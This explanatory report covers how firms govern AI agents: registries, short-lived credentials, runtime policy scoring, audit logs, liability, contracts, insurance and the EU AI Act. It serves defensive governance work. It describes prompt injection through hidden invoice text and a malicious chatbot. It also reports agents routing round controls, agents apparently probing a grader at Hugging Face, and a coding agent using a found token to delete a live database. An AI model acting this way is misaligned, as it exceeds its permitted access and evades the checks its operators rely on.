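Staff can switch on an agent inside software the firm already uses, and an agent can keep running after its project has ended. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this uncontrolled spread "agent sprawl" and recommends a central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity. A spreadsheet might be enough for the wholesaler, with a row for each agent listing its purpose, human owner, tools, logins and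 next review date. The firm could find unregistered agents by comparing the spreadsheet with the logins on its bank, email and accounting systems.

People forget to update spreadsheets, so software can enforce the inventory. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a program that refuses to start an agent whose inventory entry lacks a purpose, a risk class or an owner. The program also stores a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition, such as its prompt and tools, and checks it before each task. If someone has added a tool, the fingerprints differ and the firm must register the agent again. The check may miss changes to a rented model. If the definition only names the model, the developer can change how the model behaves without changing the fingerprint.

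Each agent also needs its own login. The US standards institute, NIST, warned in August 2026 against lending an agent a person's credentials, according to the Japanese @IT article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. If the invoice agent used a clerk's password, the bank's records would show that the clerk had paid the fraudster.

IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person. Its rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a clerk who may spend only £1,000 asks the agent to pay £4,000, the payment should fail. The payment software can apply that rule only if the request identifies both the clerk and the agent. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent serves several people or creates agents of its own.

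### Access that expires

Under least privilege, the invoice agent could read the supplier register but not edit it, and could email only addresses in the register. It would lose each permission when the task ended. Long-lived keys often leak because programs store them as plain text in settings files and logs. According to @IT, NIST suggests giving short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials.

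For each invoice, the wholesaler's software could issue a token, a temporary digital pass that opens one supplier's records for ten minutes. A thief who found the token in a log the next day could not use it. Expiry gives less protection against the agent itself, which can get a fresh token by starting another task.

To separate duties, the firm would have a clerk make all changes to bank details, after telephoning the supplier. The agent could still prepare large payments, but only the manager's login would release them. Giving the clerk's task to a second agent would separate duties less effectively, especially if both agents ran on the same model, because one forged letter could deceive both.

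### Spending and rate limits

A £5,000 ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the daily total. The wholesaler's agent makes about 98 small payments on a working day, which come to about £39,000 if they average £400. If a fault made each one £5,000, the agent would send out £490,000. A daily limit of £60,000 would leave room for a busy day and reduce the worst case by almost nine-tenths.

A rate limit restricts how often the agent can act. At 20 payments an hour, the agent could finish a normal day's work in about five hours, but a fault that repeated one payment could make only 20 copies an hour. The manager would have time to notice, particularly if the software alerted her to the repetition, as IMDA recommends. The firm should also apply its ceiling to the total paid on each invoice, or the agent could pay a £9,000 bill in two halves without approval.

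### Why access rights are not enough

Suppose the wholesaler hires temporary drivers through an agency. To check the agency's invoices, the AI agent has to read the drivers' hours in the payroll system, which also holds every employee's salary. It also has to email suppliers. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the agent reads the payroll and then emails a valve supplier, the email could contain salaries. An ordinary access system would approve both requests because it checks each one separately.

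A runtime policy can depend on the order of events. For example, software can record that the agent has opened the payroll and then block any email to an outsider for the rest of the task. Emailing an outsider before opening the payroll would be harmless, because the agent can't reveal salaries it hasn't read.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a firm can enforce a rule about an agent's earlier steps only by checking at runtime. That is true when one agent can both read the payroll and write emails, but a firm can often divide these permissions between two agents. One could read the payroll and report whether the hours match, while the other writes the emails without access to the payroll. This works only if the first agent can't put salaries in its report, so the software should accept nothing from it but a yes or no.

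### A formal model of runtime policies

Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its execution path. Before each new action, every policy calculates a score:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The inputs are:

- A: the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner
- P: the path so far
- s\*: the action the agent proposes, including its content
- Σ: a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents

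The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. In the payroll example, A is the invoice agent, P includes reading the payroll, s\* is the email to the valve supplier, and the output is 1. Σ would matter if another agent had read the payroll and passed the data on. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one.

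The same inputs must always give the same score so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. An AI monitor may give different answers to the same question, so in the model, a call to the monitor is another step in the path.

An action may fall under several policies, and the model combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

If ten policies each give an action a score of 5%, the combined score is about 40%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that low scores can add up until the software blocks an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If all ten policies are reacting to the same new bank account, much of the 40% comes from counting the same risk more than once.

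The software then lets the action pass, blocks it, or pauses it so that a person can decide or the agent can correct its plan. A firm could avoid every violation by blocking everything, but then the agent would do no work. The model therefore sets a risk budget, B:

maximise the expected value of completed work, while expected violations ≤ B

The paper applies the budget to all tasks running at one time, but a month's payments are easier to follow. Suppose 1,900 of the wholesaler's 2,000 payments score 0.001, 80 score 0.05, and 20 score 0.5.

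| Rule | Payments completed | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 2,000 | 15.9 |
| Block scores of 0.5 or more | 1,980 | 5.9 |
| Block scores of 0.05 or more | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 |

If the firm allowed up to six violations, it would block or send to the manager only the 20 riskiest payments. Blocking the next 80 would prevent about four more violations but also stop about 76 good payments.

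The model uses the score at the last step as the score for the whole task, which is a weakness. Under the paper's sample policies, an agent could email confidential data, then file the invoice and finish with a score of zero, because filing is harmless. The highest score during the task would be a safer measure.

The paper presents no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company that is building such software. The scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. Turning them into probabilities would require many records of agents' work in which people had marked the violations, and not enough of these exist yet. Until they do, a score of 0.5 could mean one violation in two payments or one in fifty, so a firm can't rely on a budget like the one above. Yes-or-no rules, such as the payroll rule, avoid this problem, and Kaptein and Khan expect most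 policies to take that form.

### Permissions and duties

Some rules concern what an agent must do after it acts. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that handles permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. An obligation is a duty created by an action the agent was free to take, and a dispensation waives that duty.

In AgenticRei's main example, a bank prohibits its payments agent from making high-value payments unless a treasury authority named in the policy approves them. After making such a payment, the agent must report it to the US authority on financial crime, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. AgenticRei denies any action that no rule permits, and does the same if it runs into an error.

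The wholesaler could require the agent to notify the manager within an hour of its first payment to a new supplier, unless she had added the supplier herself. The payment limit would also become part of the written policy, so raising it would leave a record.

AgenticRei checks each action separately, so it would not catch the payroll email unless other software supplied a record of what the agent had already read. Kaptein and colleagues' model handles that case but has no direct way to express a duty with a deadline. A firm that needed both kinds of rule would have to combine the two approaches.

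AgenticRei can record a duty and raise an alarm if the deadline passes, but it can't make the agent carry out the duty. If a report must go out, for example, ordinary software should send it.

In preliminary tests on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision. If the invoice agent took ten actions per invoice, the checks would add less than a tenth of a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The tests did not measure how many harmful actions the rules would stop or how many good ones they would block. The prototype also checks the issuer named on an approval but doesn't verify the digital signature, so it could not yet detect a forged approval.

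### Audit logs, stopping and reversal

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to know what the agent did and why the software allowed it. Kaptein and colleagues would store the path, the proposed action, the score, the decision and the version of the policies in force. Joshi and colleagues' log also identifies the version of the rules, but it leaves out the data values in each request. This protects privacy, but the investigator could not fully reproduce the decision.

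The agent must not be able to alter its own log. NIST's principles for agent identity call for a record that reveals tampering, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Staff access to the log also needs limits, because a full record of the payroll check contains payroll data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the decisions freely while controlling the underlying data more strictly.

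If a firm only switched off the model, payments the agent had already submitted would still leave the bank at four o'clock, and the agent's token might still work in other software. The wholesaler's manager therefore needs a single command that cancels waiting payments and withdraws the agent's credentials.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for responding when agents get out of control. These include having ways to block or shut down an agent quickly and restarting it only when leaders are satisfied with the safeguards, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test agents, though deployers can use them too.

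Kaptein and colleagues recommend that agents stop if the checking software fails, at least where regulators require a guarantee. IMDA recommends denying an action if the person who should approve it cannot be reached. The wholesaler would then need a clerk who could pay urgent bills by hand.

A firm can make some actions reversible with preparation. It can copy the supplier register every night, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. For an action that can't be undone, such a delay is the only chance to cancel it.

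### Staged release

IMDA advises releasing an agent gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. For the first month, the wholesaler's agent might prepare payments for a clerk to make. It might then pay regular suppliers up to £200 itself, and later handle bills up to £5,000.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, began releasing coding agents in stages in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. It is now extending access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. GovTech found that constant approval requests tired people, so it let agents run some commands without approval inside a sandbox. The staged release proved practical, but GovTech gives no count of incidents,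 so it is unclear how much harm this approach prevents.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The wholesaler might find that its payroll rule would have stopped emails to the drivers' agency about disputed hours, even though those hours were the reason for opening the payroll. It could then add an exception for the agency, limited to hours, before enforcing the rule.

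Somebody should try to break the limits before each stage. IMDA describes how consultants tested an agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. They logged in with seven accounts that had different access rights and approached forbidden subjects indirectly, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue while logged in as a property user. The wholesaler could likewise ask its agent to include a driver's salary in an email and see whether the software blocks the message.

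### Singapore's framework in practice

Singapore's framework brings most of these controls together. MDDI launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA issued a new version in May, with a further update in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Organisations are free to ignore it, although other laws still apply to their agents. It has four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront: choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy.
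- Make humans meaningfully accountable: assign responsibilities and decide which actions need approval.
- Implement technical controls and processes: build in safeguards, test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it.
- Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do, and train staff so that they keep their own skills.

In one case study, Dayos, a software company, replaced its own IT help system with an agent. Dayos set rules for the agent by scoring each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos says the change saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

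Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is too optimistic. Staff can change a password again, but they can't take back the files that an impostor copied in the meantime. A firm that sorts actions by reversibility should consider what each action makes possible as well as the action itself.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy technology, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers and short explanations of any problems. The hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

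This is a stronger solution to the payroll problem than a runtime rule, because the agent can't email a salary it has never received. But it doesn't ensure that the sums are right. The ceiling is base pay plus a margin, so with a 2% margin on a £400,000 payroll, the agent could overpay by up to £8,000 without exceeding it.

Both companies wrote about their own systems, and Terminal 3 sells the kind of protection it describes. Dayos's measured saving concerns licence fees, not safety. Neither company reports how many harmful actions its limits blocked or missed.

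### Standards from NIST and AIUC-1

NIST is still developing standards for agents. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity, which drew more than 600 responses.

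Those responses helped to shape ten principles, which NIST published on 27 October in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and that the organisation can withdraw. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but firms do not yet have complete instructions for building a system that meets them all.

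On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary would help firms compare incidents, but they would still have to work out which defences to buy.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, sets objectives that an auditor can check, such as control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but leaves the method to the firm. Joshi and colleagues suggest meeting B006 with rules that block any action not explicitly permitted. They would meet other objectives by restricting dangerous tools, requiring a person's approval for risky actions, and keeping logs. They report no audit that used their system.

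A buyer who relies on a certificate should ask which version of the agent the auditor examined and what permissions it had. A certified agent could still be dangerous if the wholesaler gave it a login that can change bank details.

### Prompt injection and unforeseen routes

Prompt injection is difficult to prevent because a language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line in white letters on a white background, asking for a list of the wholesaler's other suppliers and their prices. The manager can't see the line, but the agent reads it. If the fraudster's firm is in the register, the agent could read the order records and email the list to the fraudster without exceeding its access rights.

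Google and Singapore's government tested agents that operate a web browser. One task was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. In some cases the agent followed the instructions and visited whatever web address the chatbot gave. The account by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does not include a failure rate. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would have blocked those visits, but an attacker could still plant instructions on an approved site.

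Kaptein and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a support ticket to trick an agent into revealing a customer's account data. Their sample policy requires a check for personal data before the agent can use any. But the check doesn't show that the instruction came from an attacker, and the agent could run the check and still reveal the data. A rule that lets the agent send account data only to the customer's registered address would be more effective.

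Joshi and colleagues claim only to block forbidden actions, whatever prompted them, not to stop an attacker from influencing the model. The remaining danger therefore depends on what the firm still permits. The wholesaler would do better to use a fixed email form with spaces for only an invoice number and a missing quantity, which leaves no room for a price list. It could instead require approval for every action the agent takes after reading text from outside, but every invoice comes from outside, so the manager would have to approve every action.

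Firms should also be careful about how they count these attacks. The US practices for agents that get out of control cover only "uninstructed" actions, and treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. A firm that used this definition in its incident reports would leave out attacks like the fraudster's price list.

An agent can also find a route that nobody considered. If the wholesaler stops the agent from sending emails once it has read the payroll, the agent could still put a driver's pay in the reference field of a bank transfer, where the supplier would see it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a new restriction may push an agent towards such a route. An agent that can write and run code could even contact the bank's software directly. The sandbox has to block that route, because the request would never pass through the policy software.

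In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume current agents would not deliberately plan around their controls, but called the assumption fragile. Four months later, agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently in part to learn how a scoring program would check their work. Firms should now test whether a blocked agent looks for another way to reach the same result.

### What tight limits cost

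Neither of the two papers on runtime policies measures how much harm the rules prevent, and Singapore's framework offers recommendations and companies' own accounts. The argument for the simplest limits is still good, because an agent can't edit a register if its login doesn't allow it. The case for scoring systems is weaker until somebody tests them on real work. A firm could run its own test by mixing 50 forbidden requests with 500 ordinary ones, then counting the violations that got through and the good work the rules blocked.

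The second count matters because every unnecessary block uses up some of the time the agent saves. If the wholesaler's rules send 100 good payments a month to a clerk, who spends 15 minutes on each, that uses 25 of the 100 hours the agent saves. At £20 an hour, this costs £500, so the rules are worthwhile only if they prevent more than £500 of expected losses a month. If the rules stop 400 good payments a month, the clerk's work uses all 100 hours.

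Some limits barely interfere with an agent's work. An agent that pays bills never needs to edit bank details to do so, so removing that permission delays no payments. Limiting whom it may write to interferes more, because it can stop the agent from asking a supplier about items missing from a delivery. Handling such cases is most of what the agent can do that a script couldn't.

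## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Suppose a fraudster posing as the valve supplier emails new bank details to the wholesaler's invoice mailbox. The agent updates the supplier register, which the firm never permitted it to edit, and pays the next invoice, for £4,800, into the fraudster's account. The payment is below the £5,000 approval threshold, and the manager misses it on the afternoon list.

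Two weeks later the real supplier asks for its money. The wholesaler still has to pay, because sending £4,800 to a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt to somebody else. The supplier needs only the order, the delivery record and the unpaid invoice to make its claim. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or explain how the agent works. The wholesaler, as deployer, therefore bears the loss first, and it is harder to determine whether it can recover any of that loss from the other parties.

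| Party | What it could be liable for | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who set up the login | Usually discipline at work, not damages | Her instructions, and whether a narrower login was available |
| Accounts payable manager | The same, for careless supervision | The afternoon list, the time she had for it, and any earlier warnings |
| Board | Breach of the directors' duty of care to the company | Minutes, audit reports, and what directors knew about the agent's access |
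| Wholesaler (deployer) | The unpaid invoice, and negligence if outsiders lose money | Order and delivery records, permissions and the audit log |
| Agent supplier | Breach of contract, negligence or a defective product | The contract, test results, recommended settings and warnings |
| Model developer | Negligence or a defective product | Whether it knew of a fault and disclosed it |
| Insurer | A claim under the policy | The policy's wording, and what the wholesaler disclosed when buying it |

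Employers rarely sue staff for honest mistakes. The clerk can also reasonably say that the register offered only one kind of login, and the manager can point out that she had nine seconds for each payment. Both defences shift the blame towards whoever accepted those arrangements.

In the UK, company directors must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can delegate work but must still supervise it. They owe this duty to the company, so the company or a liquidator could enforce it, but the valve supplier normally couldn't. One loss of £4,800 would be very weak evidence that the directors had breached their duty. The case against them would be much stronger if an auditor had warned the board in January that the agent could both change bank details and make payments, the minutes recorded no discussion of the warning, and the firm lost £50,000 in June.

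### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for another, called the principal. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a commentary on American law, cites the standard definition, which requires both to consent. Software can't legally consent, has no money to pay damages and can't appear in court. *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that American courts will instead ask whether the company behind an AI agent authorised the agent's actions, but describes the issue as unsettled.

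Courts already have rules for deciding what a company has authorised. A company gives actual authority through instructions and settings, or by repeatedly letting an agent do a certain kind of task. The wholesaler never told its agent to edit bank details, but if the manager had watched it do so for six months without objecting, a court might infer permission.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably infer from the company's conduct. If the agent emailed the valve supplier to accept a price rise, the wholesaler might have to pay the higher price because it let the agent write from its official address. A company can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting the benefit, for example by selling goods that an agent ordered without permission.

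The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, explain how such rules can apply to something that isn't a person. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (who is legally treated as having acted). Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, so they could attribute an AI agent's acts to a person or company without making the agent a legal person.

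Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the firm used it. These factors are not yet a recognised legal test, and they don't affect the £4,800, which the wholesaler owes regardless of anyone's intent.

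Intent matters more in criminal law. If an agent researching a new supplier broke into a closed website, its persistence would count towards intent under the five factors, even if nobody at the firm had wanted or expected a break-in. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

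The law can treat a software company, though not its software, as an agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which the first of the Mondaq commentaries also covers, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen job applicants. The court had not found that Workday discriminated, but the ruling suggests that suppliers can't assume only their customers will be held liable.

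### Rulings on what software told the public

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

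The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" was the tribunal's paraphrase, though some accounts, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute it to the airline.

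Much of the case depended on ordinary evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it didn't produce. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries little legal weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, rather than an agent that took actions. But if a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it is hard to see why it would be less responsible for what its software does with a bank account.

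In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Like the earlier case, this one concerned statements, and neither court had to trace an action through several companies' systems. The rulings are therefore good evidence that a company can't blame its own software, but they give little guidance on how courts will divide a loss between a deployer and its suppliers.

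### California's AB 316

California has written the same principle into law through AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, cites no case in which that argument had succeeded.

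Two business groups objected that the draft might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The Senate responded in September 2025 with amendments that, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, clarify the bill's effect on other defences and evidence. Under the final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a California court heard a claim over the £4,800, the agent supplier couldn't argue that the agent had edited the register by itself, but it could argue that the wholesaler had given the agent too powerful a login and ignored advice to restrict it.

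A company that can't argue that the agent acted by itself may instead argue, using much of the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what people already know about agents. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may regard an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. This is a commentator's prediction and isn't based on a study of verdicts. But after the incidents of 2026, a large developer would struggle to claim that nobody had imagined an agent getting round a barrier.

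A bill before the US Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. The bill could make both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack other systems, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

### Claims against the suppliers

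A claimant in negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. The wholesaler would probably begin with the agent supplier, because the two have a contract. It has no contract with the model developer, which does not know of the wholesaler or its valve supplier, so it would be harder to establish that the developer owed the wholesaler a duty.

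The Business Times describes an example from a discussion paper that a Singapore working group of lawyers and technologists published in May 2026. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, and other people's personal information leaks. Courts usually ask whether a defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. That helps the victims, but they would still have to show which of several companies owed them a duty, and the company that built the model may not know that the server's owner exists.

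A similar problem arose at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment in late April 2026. The agent found an access token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that contained the live database.

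Someone left the token in the file, Cursor's product let the agent use it, Anthropic's model used it, and the cloud provider's system accepted it. If any one of these had been different, the database might have survived, so everyone is implicated if the test is what the loss depended on. To divide the blame, a court would need to know what each company knew about the danger and how easily it could have prevented the loss.

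Product liability offers another route if a court accepts that an AI system is a product. The claimant would then have to show that the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so a business that has only lost money will usually need to rely on contract or negligence. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in an agent that handles 1,999 invoices out of 2,000 correctly. A claimant might do better to show that a safer design was available, such as one that locked bank details by default.

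Even a successful claim may not be worth making. If a court put 60% of the fault on the wholesaler and 40% on the agent supplier, the wholesaler would recover £1,920, which could easily be less than it spent on lawyers.

### What the contract should settle

For a loss of this size, the contract usually matters more than the courts. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends a written profile of the agent's purpose, its access and the limits on its actions. It also advises buyers to confirm that an action outside those limits counts as a breach. Without such a term, the wholesaler could prove that its agent had edited the register and still have no claim against the supplier.

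The contract should also name the people who may enable new functions. Suppose the supplier releases an update that lets the agent change bank details automatically. If the supplier turned the function on without the wholesaler's consent, the wholesaler has a good complaint. If one of the wholesaler's clerks turned it on, the supplier will reply that the wholesaler chose it. The wholesaler could avoid this dispute by allowing only its finance director to change the setting and recording each change.

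Mayer Brown also wants contracts to provide for logs, periodic reviews and audits. The wholesaler should keep its own copy of the log, because it may need the log as evidence to sue the supplier and could otherwise have to ask the supplier for it.

AI suppliers have their own contracts, which a small customer may be unable to change. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which of the two companies bears a loss, but it can't take away the valve supplier's right to payment, because the valve supplier never agreed to it.

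A buyer with more bargaining power might obtain an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's losses, but a cap on liability can limit how much it recovers. If the wholesaler pays £300 a month for its agent and the contract caps all claims at a year's fees, it can recover at most £3,600. That would cover three-quarters of the £4,800 but only about 7% of a £50,000 fraud.

### What insurance might exclude

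A firm can't assume that its existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. A crime policy may cover theft but treat a payment differently if the firm was tricked into sending it. The agent isn't an employee, so cover for dishonest staff wouldn't obviously apply. A cyber policy may require a break-in, whereas this fraudster only sent an email. Liability insurance pays for claims by other people, not for the firm's own missing money, and directors' insurance pays only for claims against the directors.

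An exclusion for AI could remove cover the firm would otherwise have, and small differences in wording would matter. If the policy excluded any loss "arising from" the use of AI, the insurer could refuse to pay because the agent had read the email, even though a clerk might have fallen for the same trick. If it excluded only losses caused by an AI system's error, the wholesaler could argue that the fraudster caused the loss.

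The wholesaler also has to be open about the agent when it buys the policy, because a UK business must give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If it said that staff approve all payments when the agent makes 98% of them without approval, the insurer might be entitled to refuse the claim or reduce the payout.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is mainly about preventing harm, not compensating people for it. Most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Acting autonomously does not by itself make a system high-risk. Paying suppliers is in none of the eight areas, however large the payments.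 If the wholesaler had a branch in the EU and used the same agent to choose which job applicants to interview there, that use would be in a high-risk area.

Intended use is hard to establish for an agent that can do many kinds of work. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider (the Act's term for the developer) clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on the heavier duties. The original provider must then help the deployer comply, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use.

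Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. They must suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

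Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. The provider has to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but in their view the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement complex ones. For instance, the provider of a recruitment agent might specify that a person should approve every rejection, while the deployer has a trained manager read a weekly summary. The gap may be narrower than they suggest. If the instructions for use plainly required approval of every rejection, the deployer would struggle to argue that reading a weekly summary followed them.

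Their doubts about whether the duties suit agents are more convincing. A stop button helps only if somebody recognises when to press it, and there may be no safe state after an irreversible action. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights, but only once or periodically, and an agent's behaviour can change between assessments. The companies that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories.

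The EU has also given firms more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI, so some firms may reach those dates without knowing whether the duties apply to them.

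People harmed by a high-risk AI system can't sue under the EU AI Act, although they may have claims under other EU laws. Enforcement depends on national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025. By comparison, METR employed 30 people, mainly to evaluate the risks of agents. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link may be unclear when several companies' systems are involved.

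Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them badly. They suggest using contract law, financial regulation and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, more. This only partly supports the case for existing law, because they also want regulators to have more expertise and to keep track of what agents do after deployment.

### Rules that escape the firm's controls

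Inside a firm, responsibility can be separated from control. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where people start tasks and software routes them, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie. A firm that lets an outside company's agent route all its work may still have to defend every result.

One argument is that a firm should decide what to hand over by asking how easily the work can be checked and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else through a contract, a warranty or insurance. Reading the total on an invoice is easy to check, and an outside provider can guarantee its accuracy, so a firm can safely buy that service. Approving a new supplier takes judgement, and the responsibility stays with named people. A firm might therefore buy a risk score for each supplier but keep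 the approval, and the evidence for it, in its own system.

Staff can blur the boundary by writing rules into an agent's instructions. Suppose the wholesaler's policy is to telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. A clerk tired of complaints about late payment adds a line telling the agent to use any new details for the next invoice. That line now determines where the firm's money goes, but it has no owner, version history or tests, and nobody has compared it with the policy.

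Somebody will eventually have to find such rules, test them and reconcile them with the policy. Hydari and Muzaffar call this work "rule debt", by analogy with technical debt, the future repairs that programmers create when they take shortcuts. They expect the work to fall mainly on the customer, which remains responsible for the decisions, and not on the agent's supplier.

The clerk's line would also change who is to blame for the £4,800. Without it, the agent exceeded its delegated authority and the wholesaler may have a claim against the supplier, but if the line was there, the agent did what an employee had told it to do. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the instructions as they stood on the day of the payment. The firm should therefore keep dated versions, limit who can edit them and require approval for changes that affect money.

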